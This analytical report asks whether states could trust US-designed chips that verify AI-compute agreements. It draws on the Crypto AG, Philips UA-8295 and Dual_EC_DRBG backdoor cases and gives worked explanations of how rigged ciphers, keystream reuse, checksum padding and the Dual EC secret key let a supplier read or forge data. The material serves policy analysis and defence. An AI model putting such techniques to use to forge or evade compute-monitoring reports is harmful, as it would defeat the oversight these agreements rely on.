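# Rigged security products and foreign trust in US-made verification chips

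## Why a verification chip requires trust in its supplier

A verification chip is hardware in or beside an AI processor that produces evidence about where the processor is or what it computes, for another party to check. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has proposed such chips as a way for rival states to hold each other to an agreement on AI without handing over their models, data or code. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of advanced AI processors, so an American firm or agency would be an obvious designer for the verification chip too. But in one proven case, and probably in others, US intelligence agencies sold or promoted security products that let them secretly read users' communications. Any government that Washington offers such a chip knows this history. How much should it count against the chip, and how much does it count in practice?

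Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to cap the computation used to train any one AI model. In a data centre in China, US-designed chips beside the AI processors tally the training computation and send reports to both governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar agreement, in which member states add verification hardware to a substantial share of their data-centre AI chips. The hardware reports but does not enforce anything. If a state cheats or stops sending evidence, it can expect the others to retaliate by other means, probably including leaving the agreement.

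No such agreement exists. The nearest thing to one in late 2026 is an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Reporting to one government is further along. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, verifies which chips a provider has, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. (Proposals for location verification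 usually rely on timing. A chip that answers a server within ten milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal outruns light.)

### Three roles and their fears

The supplier is whoever designs or makes the chip, including any agency that secretly directs the work. In this example, China is the host state, and its facilities contain the equipment that checks its activity. The United States is the inspecting state, which relies on the equipment's reports to judge whether China complies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the host the Prover and the inspecting state the Verifier, terms from computer security.

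This example is hard because the supplier and the inspecting state are on the same side. It is harder still because the agreement binds both countries. The same chip would presumably go into American data centres, where China would be the inspecting state and would have to believe an American chip's reports about American training.

A verification chip also depends on more than one supplier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies that could each introduce a weakness, and treats hardware backdoors as a serious concern in this setting because the attackers would be so capable. A commercial buyer can usually trust at least one company in the supply chain. Baker and colleagues note that this may not hold between states, since one government could coordinate the designer, the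 manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user against an outside inspector.

China's most obvious fear is spying beyond what the agreement allows, because a verification chip needs access to a great deal of data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, in which an auxiliary processor sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It should output only a short conclusion, such as that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. But the processor would also have access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A hidden function could leak the weights, which would be worth far more to a rival than any compliance report. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, a designer could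 build hidden functions for espionage or sabotage into monitoring devices.

The sabotage worry is mostly about a kill switch, a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. Sharma (2026) explains in *'Kill switch'* that the chip usually detects a breach of a licensing or export policy and then refuses to start, blocks certain work or locks itself into a restricted mode. Sharma reports no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel publicly acknowledging that it disabled customers' chips over an export-control violation.

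Openly documented functions could raise the same fear as secret ones, because some published proposals include the power to switch chips off. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence, and they mention deactivating chips that turn up in export-controlled countries. In flexHEG, the auxiliary processor could block the AI chip unless new firmware (the low-level software built into a device) is installed every three months or so. Whoever approves the firmware could then stop a data centre by withholding approval. Baker and colleagues observe that in typical chips the hardware vendor approves the firmware. Petrie and colleagues would instead allow the owner, or a quorum of states, to control the chip's rules, but China would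 still need a way to confirm that nobody else holds a key.

Both governments would worry about false reports. American inspectors would fear that Chinese engineers, who have constant physical access to the chip, will alter it to under-report. China would fear that the supplier can forge a report of a violation that never happened. Much of the risk depends on who has the chip's private key, a secret number stored inside it that it uses to digitally sign each report. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign any report they like.

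The natural way for an honest supplier to show good faith is to open its design to the other side, but this could expose its intellectual property. Baker and colleagues expect that securing every layer of the hardware and software may require significant disclosures of such property.

Arms control addresses these fears with two checks, called host certification and inspector authentication. In host certification, the host state checks that equipment reveals and does no more than the parties agreed. In inspector authentication, the inspecting state checks that the equipment and its data are genuine and unaltered. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, provided for both. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the treaty's rules for each. For certification, the host could partly dismantle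 the inspectors' equipment in an eight-hour examination. For authentication, the inspectors confirmed that their neutron detectors still responded to a calibration source.

The two checks interfere with each other. Vavrek and colleagues point out that certification gives the host intrusive access to the equipment, and with it a prime opportunity to tamper. The conflict is sharper for a chip like flexHEG, whose enclosure wipes the private key when anyone tries to open it. The enclosure stops Chinese engineers from altering the chip, but it also stops them from examining the actual unit that will run in their data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the inspectors' usual safeguards as tamper-indicating devices, data authentication and equipment tests. These all protect the inspecting state against the host, but don't show the host what the supplier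 put in the equipment.

### Why security products attract subversion

A backdoor is a hidden way into a product that its maker or another party can use without the owner's knowledge. A crude example is a master password that opens every unit of a certain model. An agency could plant a backdoor in almost any electronic product, but security products are the most useful targets because governments encrypt what they most want to hide, so the agency doesn't have to pick out the valuable information itself.

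The other attraction of rigging a security product is that it still works normally for its owner. Unlike a pump with a sabotaged valve, which eventually floods the basement, a cipher machine with a sabotaged cipher still encrypts and decrypts messages correctly, and the only difference is that someone else can read them too.

A random-number generator produces the unpredictable numbers used for encryption keys, such as those a phone needs each time it opens a secure connection to a bank. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, far too many for anyone to try. But suppose somebody rigs the generator so that someone who knows the trick can narrow its output to 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion. That person can try them all in minutes on an ordinary computer. The keys are still 128 bits long and still look random to their owner. In a verification chip, the same component would probably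 supply the signing key, so a rigged generator could let that person both read the host's data and forge the chip's reports.

A skilled outsider who takes apart a product rigged this way may find the weakness and use it too. An asymmetric backdoor avoids this problem for the attacker because only the holder of a secret number can use it, even if everyone can read the full design. The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung introduced the idea in 1996. In one version, the product generates its owner's keys in pairs as usual, a public key to hand out and a private key to keep, but it chooses them so that the attacker can use his secret number to work out the private key from the public one. Nobody else can do this, and if the attacker has done the job well, nobody can tell from the keys alone that anything is wrong.

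Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to be fully open source and auditable. Outside experts could then search the design for weaknesses, and they would probably find a crude backdoor. If the backdoor is asymmetric, they may find a suspicious structure but be unable to exploit it or to show that anyone can.

A backdoor can be in a chip's hardware as well as its software. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture, for example a few extra transistors that leak the signing key when a particular sequence of inputs arrives. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) judge in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that current inspection techniques cannot confirm the absence of undeclared logic among millions of transistors at a scale of about 50 nanometres. For nuclear warheads, they instead built an instrument from roughly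 500 separate components, each big enough to check individually, but they concede that somebody could still substitute a malicious part during fabrication or shipping. Building from separate components is hardly feasible for a verification chip that has to keep pace with an AI processor.

### Where subversion can enter

An intelligence agency that controls a supplier also controls most of what a customer might use to check the product, including the machine, the manual, the spare parts and the repair engineer. The main case is Crypto AG, the Swiss cipher-machine maker that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. Comparing a machine with its documentation was little help to Crypto AG's customers, because the company supplied both.

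Subverting a published design has a wider effect, because honest companies then build the weakness into their products. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator published by the US standards institute NIST, is suspected of having been subverted in this way. In such a case every unit matches the documents, so the weakness can be found only by examining the design itself. According to Baker and colleagues, a state that distrusts a chip's designer must verify that the hardware matches the claimed design, and then separately verify that the design contains no backdoor.

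A later change to code or hardware can compromise a product even if its supplier is honest and the standard it follows is sound. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced in 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in its own firewalls. Comparison is much more useful for detecting this kind of change than a flaw present from the start, because inspectors can check the product against an earlier version. A verification chip that takes new firmware every three months would create four opportunities a year for such a change, and a host state that had certified the chip at installation would have to inspect it again after each update.

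The categories overlap. Juniper's firewalls, for example, also used Dual_EC_DRBG. Distinguishing the categories is useful mainly because a check that works against one route can be worthless against another.

### What the evidence can establish

Leaked secret documents are the best evidence of intent, because they record what an agency set out to do and whom it meant to deceive. They are weaker evidence of results. Officials who write the history of their own operation have reason to overstate its success, and a plan to weaken a line of machines does not prove that the machine in a particular embassy was weak.

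A mathematical proof can show that whoever chose the constants in a standard could have kept a secret number that unlocks it, but not that they did. Finding out what a device actually contained requires forensics. An analyst who compares two versions of a firewall's code can tell what changed and roughly when, but can seldom tell from the code who changed it.

Arms-control practice is evidence of what states demand of monitoring equipment when the stakes are high, though that equipment was far simpler than an AI chip. An official statement shows what position a government chose to take in public. A ministry that complains of backdoors may believe they exist, may want leverage in a trade dispute, or both. Laboratory tests can measure how often a method catches trojans that the researchers planted themselves, but the method may not work as well against a trojan that a state has worked to hide.

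Purchases are harder to fake than statements because they cost money, but they seldom reveal a motive. In November 2026 Bessent said that Chinese buyers were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence. Distrust of American hardware would explain this, but so would the reason Bessent gave in The Straits Times, that China is trying to build up its own chips. Sales also depend on the seller. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so sales figures after that point don't show what Chinese buyers would have chosen.

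## Crypto AG: what leaked histories, an inquiry and the machines show

Crypto AG grew out of the business of the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin. During the Second World War he licensed a cipher machine to the US Army, which took about 140,000 units. He also became friends with William Friedman, later the chief cryptologist of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decrypts foreign communications for the United States. Hagelin moved to Switzerland in 1948, and his company followed in 1952. Its customers were mostly governments that did not build their own cipher machines.

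Hagelin's cooperation with American intelligence began informally. The National Security Archive (2020), a group that publishes declassified documents, describes a 1951 meeting between Hagelin and Friedman at the Cosmos Club in Washington. The meeting reportedly helped bring about a "gentlemen's understanding" about the company's machines. Papers the US government released in 2015 show that an unwritten agreement existed by 1955. Hagelin told the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, how his models worked and which countries were buying them, and he withheld the more advanced CX-52 from some customers.

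When Hagelin retired in 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG for $5.75 million and took half each. Their representatives signed the agreement in Munich, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The BND called the operation Thesaurus and later Rubicon, and the CIA called it Minerva. The agencies owned the company through bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the paper certificates, so even its managers supposedly did not know who owned it.

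The BND sold its half in 1993 for $17 million. The Daily Beast attributes its exit to fear of exposure, which had grown after Iran arrested the Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler in 1992. The CIA continued alone until about 2018, when the company went into liquidation and two new firms bought its assets.

The usual figures for the operation's scale come from the agencies' own histories. According to these, more than 120 governments bought the machines, and at times the operation supplied at least 40 per cent of everything the NSA decrypted from cipher machines and about 90 per cent of the BND's diplomatic reporting. Nobody outside the agencies can check these percentages, but there is better evidence for the company's reach. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020), which draws on Dutch intelligence sources, puts the company's share of the non-communist market at around 70 to 80 per cent. Some customers received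 unrigged machines, however, so the number of buyers overstates the number of victims.

### How the rigging worked

A cipher machine of this kind turns the user's key into a long run of numbers, the key stream, and adds it to the message number by number. The recipient's machine has the same key, so it produces the same stream and subtracts it. An eavesdropper who can't predict the stream can't read the message. Crypto AG's secret owners therefore needed machines whose key streams they could reconstruct but other eavesdroppers could not.

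Much of the rigging of the early mechanical machines required no change to the mechanism. Hagelin sold different models to different countries, and the NSA wrote the operating manuals for some CX-52s so that customers would not use the machine's full strength. A customer who took such a machine apart would have found nothing wrong, because the weakness was in the settings the manual recommended. A host state could make the same mistake with a verification chip if it certified the hardware and then configured it as the supplier advised.

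Electronic machines gave the agencies more scope to rig the encryption, since a chip could contain a weak algorithm from the start. According to UC San Diego lecture slides that cite the Washington Post's account of the operation, the weaknesses had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

The first requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Many electronic machines built their key streams from shift registers, which are rows of cells that each hold one bit. At every step the bits move along one place, the last one drops out, and a fixed rule computes a new bit to fill the gap. As a textbook illustration (Crypto AG's own designs differed), suppose a machine has three 40-bit registers whose starting contents are the key. At each step the machine outputs the first register's bit if the second register's bit is 1, and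 the third register's bit if it is 0. There are 2^120 possible keys, about 1.3 × 10^36, and the output has as many ones as zeros.

Yet the output agrees with the first register three-quarters of the time. It always agrees when the second register gives a 1, and it agrees by chance in half of the other cases. An analyst who has a stretch of key stream, perhaps from a message whose text he can guess, can therefore try all 2^40 settings of the first register while ignoring the other two. He keeps the setting that matches the stream about 75 per cent of the time, since wrong settings match about 50 per cent. He finds the third register the same way and then the second. The attack takes three searches of about a trillion settings each, instead of one search of 10^36.

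Jacobs reports that these correlation attacks were already common among intelligence agencies when academics published them in the late 1980s. A customer's own mathematicians could have tested a machine honestly in 1975 and approved it because they did not know to test for them.

The agencies could also shorten the effective length of the key, which Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, lists as a popular method. The owner still enters a long key, but the machine uses only part of it. *BSEA-1* (2019), which studies backdoors in ciphers that use key streams, describes a related technique. Many machines combine a long-term key with a fresh message key so that no two messages use the same key stream, and the designer can let the message key take too few values. With 65,536 possible message keys, for example, about 300 messages give an even chance that two of them share one.

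Sharing a key stream is disastrous. Suppose an embassy encrypts the words ACCEPT and REJECT with the same stream, counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on, and starting again from 0 after 25:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | A (0) | C (2) | C (2) | E (4) | P (15) | T (19) |
| Second message | R (17) | E (4) | J (9) | E (4) | C (2) | T (19) |
| Shared key stream | 7 | 21 | 3 | 14 | 9 | 25 |
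| First ciphertext | H (7) | X (23) | F (5) | S (18) | Y (24) | S (18) |
| Second ciphertext | Y (24) | Z (25) | M (12) | S (18) | L (11) | S (18) |
| Second ciphertext minus first | 17 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

An eavesdropper sees only the two ciphertexts. When he subtracts one from the other, the key stream cancels because it is in both. The result, in the last row, is REJECT minus ACCEPT. The zeros show that the messages have the same fourth letter and the same sixth. He then guesses the first message and adds the last row to get the second. If he tries DELAYS, he gets UGSALS, which is nonsense. If he tries ACCEPT, he gets REJECT. Other pairs of words could also fit six letters, but over a whole telegram only the right guess will keep producing sensible text in the other message. He can then subtract the right text from its ciphertext to recover the key stream, and use that to read any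 third message enciphered with it.

Governments have made this mistake without anyone's help. Turkey used French machines with a key tape that would have made its messages unbreakable if each stretch had encrypted only one message. According to Jacobs, the Turks ran the tapes in a loop, reusing them many times, and many foreign services read the messages. So the second requirement, that a weakness should look like human error, was realistic. An investigator who finds two messages with the same key stream can't easily tell whether the supplier arranged it or a clerk forgot to change the tape.

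### The leaked histories and what they get wrong

The operation became public in February 2020, when the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported on secret documents. NPR, which interviewed the Post's reporter Greg Miller, reported that he had obtained a CIA study and that ZDF had a similar account from the BND. Bernd Schmidbauer, who had overseen intelligence in the German chancellery, confirmed the operation to ZDF.

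The best check on the CIA study, *MINERVA: A History*, is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The study is just under 100 pages long, and American officials wrote it after 2000 with help from German officials. GPDel obtained a copy from Swiss intelligence and had no doubt that it was authentic. But the committee found the passages on Switzerland imprecise and in some details demonstrably false, and suspected that the American authors knew little about the country.

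The study also ends in 1995, so it can't support the claim that the CIA kept the company until 2018, a date that comes from the 2020 press investigation. The Swiss files cover some of the later years. After Swiss foreign intelligence became a civilian office in 2001, it secured reliable access to technical knowledge of the company's ciphers with the consent of the American agencies, which they could hardly have given if they had already left.

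The German papers have a different weakness. Jacobs lists four, dated between 2009 and 2012, and one is explicitly a record from memory. Journalists quoted selected passages from the American and German documents but had not published the CIA study when GPDel reported. Most readers therefore know the histories through extracts that journalists chose from accounts by officials who regarded the operation as a triumph.

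Jacobs, a professor of computer security at Radboud University, compared some of their claims with the recollections of Dutch codebreakers. His main discovery was a European signals-intelligence alliance called Maximator. Denmark started it in 1976 with Sweden and West Germany. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. The BND told its partners how the algorithms in rigged machines worked, but each partner had to find its own way of breaking them. Jacobs has three independent sources in Dutch intelligence for the alliance's existence, as well as the covers of several meeting booklets, but many of the finer details rest on single sources.

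One of the alliance's successes was against Argentina, whose navy and diplomats used Crypto AG's HC550 and HC570. The two models shared an algorithm that the CIA and the BND had rigged. The BND gave the Dutch the details, and they were reading Argentine messages before the Falklands War of 1982. GCHQ had neglected Argentina and was not reading them. A source who took part told Jacobs that a Dutch specialist travelled to Britain to explain the machines and left GCHQ to work out the rest. According to one of the BND papers, the British got the solution from the Americans instead. Jacobs thinks that GCHQ may have asked both and that the Dutch answered first.

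When the Argentines realised that Britain was reading their messages, they kept the rigged machines but began changing their keys every hour instead of every three days. An hour's traffic might not give the codebreakers enough text to work with. The rigging weakened the encryption without removing it, so careful users could still make their messages much harder to read.

The Dutch sources contradict the usual story of two famous episodes. According to a BND paper, Iran used Crypto AG machines for the messages about the murder of Shapour Bakhtiar, a former prime minister, in Paris in 1991. But a source close to the case told Jacobs that the Iranians had used a manual cipher, which the Dutch and apparently many others broke. The histories also suggest that President Reagan endangered the operation in 1986 by revealing that the US knew of Libyan messages about the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque.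 But the Dutch never saw Crypto AG traffic from Libya, though they admit that they didn't intercept the messages in question. Jacobs suspects that the people who wrote most of the histories were not close to the technical work and credited Crypto AG with too much. This is a reason to treat the 40 and 90 per cent figures as the agencies' claims, but it doesn't cast doubt on the ownership or the rigging.

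Maximator also shows how widely such a secret can spread. Another BND document lists Denmark, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries that learned how to exploit the machines, but not who owned the company. A host state worried about a backdoor in an American chip would have to consider everyone Washington might share it with.

### What the Swiss inquiry found

GPDel questioned 32 current and former officials and found its most valuable documents in a former military bunker that Swiss intelligence had converted into a private archive. The documents show that from autumn 1993 Swiss foreign intelligence had reliable information that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the firm exported machines with weak encryption. The service began collecting technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too, and it did not warn the customers.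 GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for the company's actions, because the service later worked with the Americans by mutual agreement. The cooperation was legal, but the service kept it from successive defence ministers.

The inquiry also uncovered an early attempt to inspect the machines. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development correctly told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build deliberate flaws into machines for foreign customers. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and in 1979 it recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. It took until 1982 to get one, from a neighbouring country. In 1983 the office reported that it could not prove the allegation, but could not rule out manipulation either, because the machine's logic circuits did not match their description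 in the user documentation.

The police had an insider's accusation and technical experts with a machine to examine, but still could not establish whether it was rigged. This particular unit may have been sound, and the office soon shifted its attention to machines in use in Switzerland. But this was the closest the Crypto AG case came to host certification, and it failed under fairly favourable conditions. Circuits of the early 1980s were also far simpler than an AI processor.

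Interviews also failed to expose the rigging. After Bühler's accusations reached the press in 1994, the federal police questioned him and 20 other current or former employees and board members. Only two could report alleged manipulation, and the others knew of it only from hearsay. The police closed the case without establishing who owned the firm, although their colleagues in foreign intelligence knew and kept quiet. Most Crypto AG staff could have sworn in good faith that their machines had not been rigged. The same could be true of engineers at an American chip company if an agency had recruited only two or three of their colleagues.

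GPDel's account also has gaps. Swiss intelligence broke the rules by destroying papers from its dealings with foreign partners as late as 2014. A second report of about 90 pages, by the former federal judge Niklaus Oberholzer, is secret. GPDel's account is still the most independent evidence in the case, because the committee could compare the CIA's account with files that another government had kept at the time.

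### What surviving machines show

Maatje and Stevens (2026) point out in *Forensic Cryptanalysis of the Backdoored UA-8295 Message Terminal* that few examinations of rigged equipment are public. They examined the UA-8295, a portable terminal for sending encrypted text over military radios. Nokia, not Crypto AG, developed it for the Finnish forces, and the Dutch company Philips sold it abroad.

Nokia's version used DES, a published American standard that cryptographers then considered strong. According to Crypto Museum's *UA-8295*, the NSA approached Philips in 1984 and asked it to sell the terminal worldwide in two forms. NATO customers would get Nokia's original firmware, and other customers would get firmware with an NSA algorithm that appeared stronger than DES but that the NSA could break. Philips agreed. France received the original, and from 1985 Philips supplied the NSA's weakened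 version to other buyers under the same model number.

The disguise was thorough. The two versions display the same version number and have the same date and size. They even have the same checksum, a total computed from all the bytes in a memory chip so that any accidental change shows up. Crypto Museum's *SBT algorithm* explains how the NSA managed this. Its code was shorter than the DES code it replaced, so the programmers filled the spare space with bytes that brought the total back to the original figure. (If the original bytes add up to 60 and the replacements add up to 45, a filler byte of 15 restores the total.)

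The only way to tell the versions apart from outside is to enter a known key and read the four-letter check group the terminal computes from it. A key of fifteen As gives KPOD on Nokia's version and JJDI on the NSA's. A customer who owned only the weakened terminal had nothing to compare it with. The padding trick would fail against the cryptographic hashes engineers use today, because nobody knows how to pad a file to match a good hash. But a hash doesn't help if the supplier's declared file already contains the weakness.

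The algorithm looks respectable. It loads a 64-bit key into a shift register, steps the register 64 times and rearranges the bits. It then puts the result through eight rounds of shuffling and table look-ups to make eight bytes of key stream, and repeats the process for the next eight. According to an internal NSA document, customers could have their own versions of the 16 look-up tables and two of the fixed rearrangements, and choose seven bits of a start-up setting, without affecting the NSA's ability to break the cipher. These choices would have made customers feel that the cipher was partly theirs. If a supplier invites a host state to choose some of a verification chip's secret values, the host needs to know whether the chip's security depends on those values.

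The evidence that the NSA was behind the weakened version comes from that undated document, a pair of memory chips from an anonymous source, and the notes of Cees Jansen, the Philips cryptographer who evaluated the algorithm in 1985. This is less than an official admission, but the pieces fit together well. *Description of the NSA manipulated SBT algorithm* (2024), a draft analysis, starts by comparing the original memory contents with the altered ones. Maatje and Stevens went further and asked how the backdoor works and which attack it was meant for. They also propose a "Backdoor Conjecture" to help analysts reason about such designs. Four decades later, identifying the intended attack was still a research problem for specialists who had both versions and knew that one was rigged.

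The UA-8295 was part of a pattern at Philips. The PX-1000, a pocket terminal from the small Dutch firm Text Lite, originally used DES. According to Jacobs, the NSA paid Philips tens of millions of dollars to buy the rights and the remaining stock, and to sell a new version with an NSA algorithm. Crypto Museum records that in 2022 a researcher known as Stef published code that breaks the new version. The break shows that the weakness is real. It does not prove intent by itself, since many honestly designed ciphers from the 1980s have also been broken, but the payment supplies a motive.

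Dutch codebreakers designed a weakened algorithm for a third Philips machine, which insiders called Beroflex, but the machine still took a lot of work to break. It was a commercial version of the Aroflex, a terminal that NATO had approved. Breaking it meant trying 2^24 (about 16.8 million) systems of equations, each with 150 equations in about 110 unknowns. General-purpose computers of the time were not powerful enough. Philips' research laboratory designed a chip that processed one system in 150 clock cycles at a million cycles per second, so the whole search took at most 42 minutes. Even the CIA history acknowledges that the NSA had to get the special device from the Dutch. If a customer's own experts had attacked the Beroflex for a year and failed, the customer would have learned very little about whether it was safe.

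### Neutrals, allies and abstainers

Buyers had sensible reasons to choose Crypto AG, a private company in a neutral country with no visible tie to either superpower. GPDel observes that firms based in Switzerland benefit abroad from this image of neutrality, which makes them attractive as cover for a foreign intelligence service. A verification chip would therefore not be safe merely because it came from a Swiss or Singaporean firm rather than an American one, unless outsiders could establish who controls the firm.

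The United States also targeted allies. When Turkey, a NATO member, wanted new equipment from Crypto AG, the company's American owners wanted to sell it rigged machines, but its German owners objected. They could not agree, so the United States turned to Philips through a Dutch security agency. Jansen admitted in Argos' *Former Philips top cryptographer admits to compromising encryption devices* that he altered the Aroflex terminals meant for Turkey.

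The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature* (2020) reports that the Soviet Union and China avoided Crypto AG and relied on their own cipher technology. China therefore escaped the operation, and its leaders can read the case as proof that their policy was right. GPDel reached a similar conclusion for Switzerland. It believes that Crypto AG never supplied the Swiss authorities with weak machines, partly because the authorities could check the equipment and even influence its design. Such oversight is possible only with suppliers that develop and produce in Switzerland, so the committee considers it irresponsible for the government to buy encryption from foreign suppliers.

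A country that distrusts foreign cipher machines can build its own, because only the owner has to trust the machine. But both China and the United States have to trust a verification chip, and the United States would have no more reason to trust one that China designed and made alone than China would have to trust a US-made one.

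## Dual_EC_DRBG: how a public standard could contain a secret key

Countries that build their own encryption equipment still need algorithms, and engineers often take these from published standards. In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random-number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). Anyone could download the full design for free. The design includes two fixed points, P and Q, which the NSA supplied. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. Dual EC is therefore a suspected asymmetric backdoor.

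### Adding points on a curve

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. Cryptographers use whole numbers modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 17, for example, 20 becomes 3 and −11 becomes 6. The point (5, 1) is on this curve because 5³ + 2 × 5 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, and 1² is also 1.

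To add two points on the curve, we take the straight line through them, find the third point where it meets the curve, and flip the sign of y there. The line through (5, 1) and (6, 3) is y = 2x − 9, which also meets the curve at (10, 11). Flipping the sign of 11 gives −11, or 6 modulo 17, so (5, 1) + (6, 3) = (10, 6). To add a point to itself, we use the line that just touches the curve there, which gives (5, 1) + (5, 1) = (6, 3).

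Call the point (5, 1) Q. Adding it to itself repeatedly gives its multiples:

| Q | 2Q | 3Q | 4Q | 5Q | 6Q | 7Q | 8Q | 9Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

The next nine multiples are the same points in reverse order with the sign of y flipped, so 10Q is (7, 11) and 18Q is (5, 16). 19Q is a special point that acts as zero, so 20Q = Q and the sequence repeats. Mathematicians say that Q has order 19.

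Multiplying a point by a huge number is quick, because a computer can keep doubling (2Q, 4Q, 8Q and so on) and add up the multiples it needs. On a large curve, it is hard to reverse the process and find which multiple of Q a given point is. You can look up the answer in the table for this small curve, but P-256, the curve that most users of Dual EC relied on, has about 2^256 points, and the best known methods for ordinary computers would take about 2^128 steps.

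### The generator and its secret number

Dual EC keeps a secret number s, called its state. In simplified form, each step outputs the x-coordinate of sQ and then makes the x-coordinate of sP the new state. An outsider who sees the output can't recover s without solving the hard problem.

But P and Q are related. P-256 has a prime number of points, so every point on it except zero is a multiple of Q, and there must be a number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d doesn't need to find s. He takes the point sQ, which he can recover from the output, and multiplies it by d:

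d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so he can now compute every later output just as the generator does.

On the small curve, let d = 7, so P = 7Q = (0, 6), and let the generator start with s = 3. It computes 3Q = (10, 6) and outputs the x-coordinate, 10. Its next state is the x-coordinate of 3P = 21Q = 2Q = (6, 3), which is 6.

The attacker sees only the 10. He puts x = 10 into the curve's equation and gets y² = 2, which is true for y = 6 and y = 11. He takes (10, 6) and multiplies it by 7, which gives (6, 3), so he knows that the next state is 6. Since 6Q = (16, 13), he predicts that the next output will be 16, and it is. If he had chosen (10, 11) instead, he would have got (6, 14), which has the same x-coordinate. He never had to learn that s was 3. (The curve is so small that the state now returns to 3 and the outputs repeat 10, 16, 10, 16 for ever.)

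The real generator drops the first 16 bits of each 256-bit x-coordinate on P-256 and outputs the other 240, or 30 bytes. The attacker has to try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. About half of them give x-coordinates that don't belong to any point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,000 candidates. He computes the next output from each candidate and keeps the one that matches the generator's actual next output.

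The small curve can show this too. In binary, 10 is 01010. Suppose the generator drops the first two digits and outputs 010, which is 2. The full number could be 2 or 10, since the other possibilities, 18 and 26, are too large. No point on the curve has an x-coordinate of 2, so the full number must be 10.

In the standard, P is the usual starting point for the curve, but the choice of Q is unexplained. A designer can easily arrange to know d by picking a number e, setting Q = eP and computing d from e. In the small example, e is 11, because 7 × 11 = 77, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. Everyone else has only P and Q and would have to solve the hard problem of finding d from them.

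### Warnings before 2013

The first published criticisms of Dual EC were about bias in its output, not the backdoor. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output was measurably less random than it should be, and two researchers in Eindhoven soon improved his attack. The obvious fix was to discard far more bits of each output. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) point out in *Dual EC* that this would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker can guess 16 missing bits but not 128. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without the fix.

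Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft brought the backdoor to wide attention in August 2007, in a short talk at a cryptography conference. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, describe an experiment in which they chose a secret number and replaced Q with a value computed from it. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. They didn't know how the designer had chosen Q, so they couldn't tell whether the designer knew the secret number corresponding to the original Q.

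That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier advised Wired readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

Some people in the standards world had known about the problem for years. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described the backdoor, and ways to prevent it, in a patent application of January 2005. The US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense, which did not ask for it to be kept secret, so a full explanation was public by July 2006, a year before the Microsoft talk. Bernstein and colleagues report that it went largely unnoticed until December 2013. Publishing a chip's design would likewise give outsiders a chance to find a problem, but they could still miss it.

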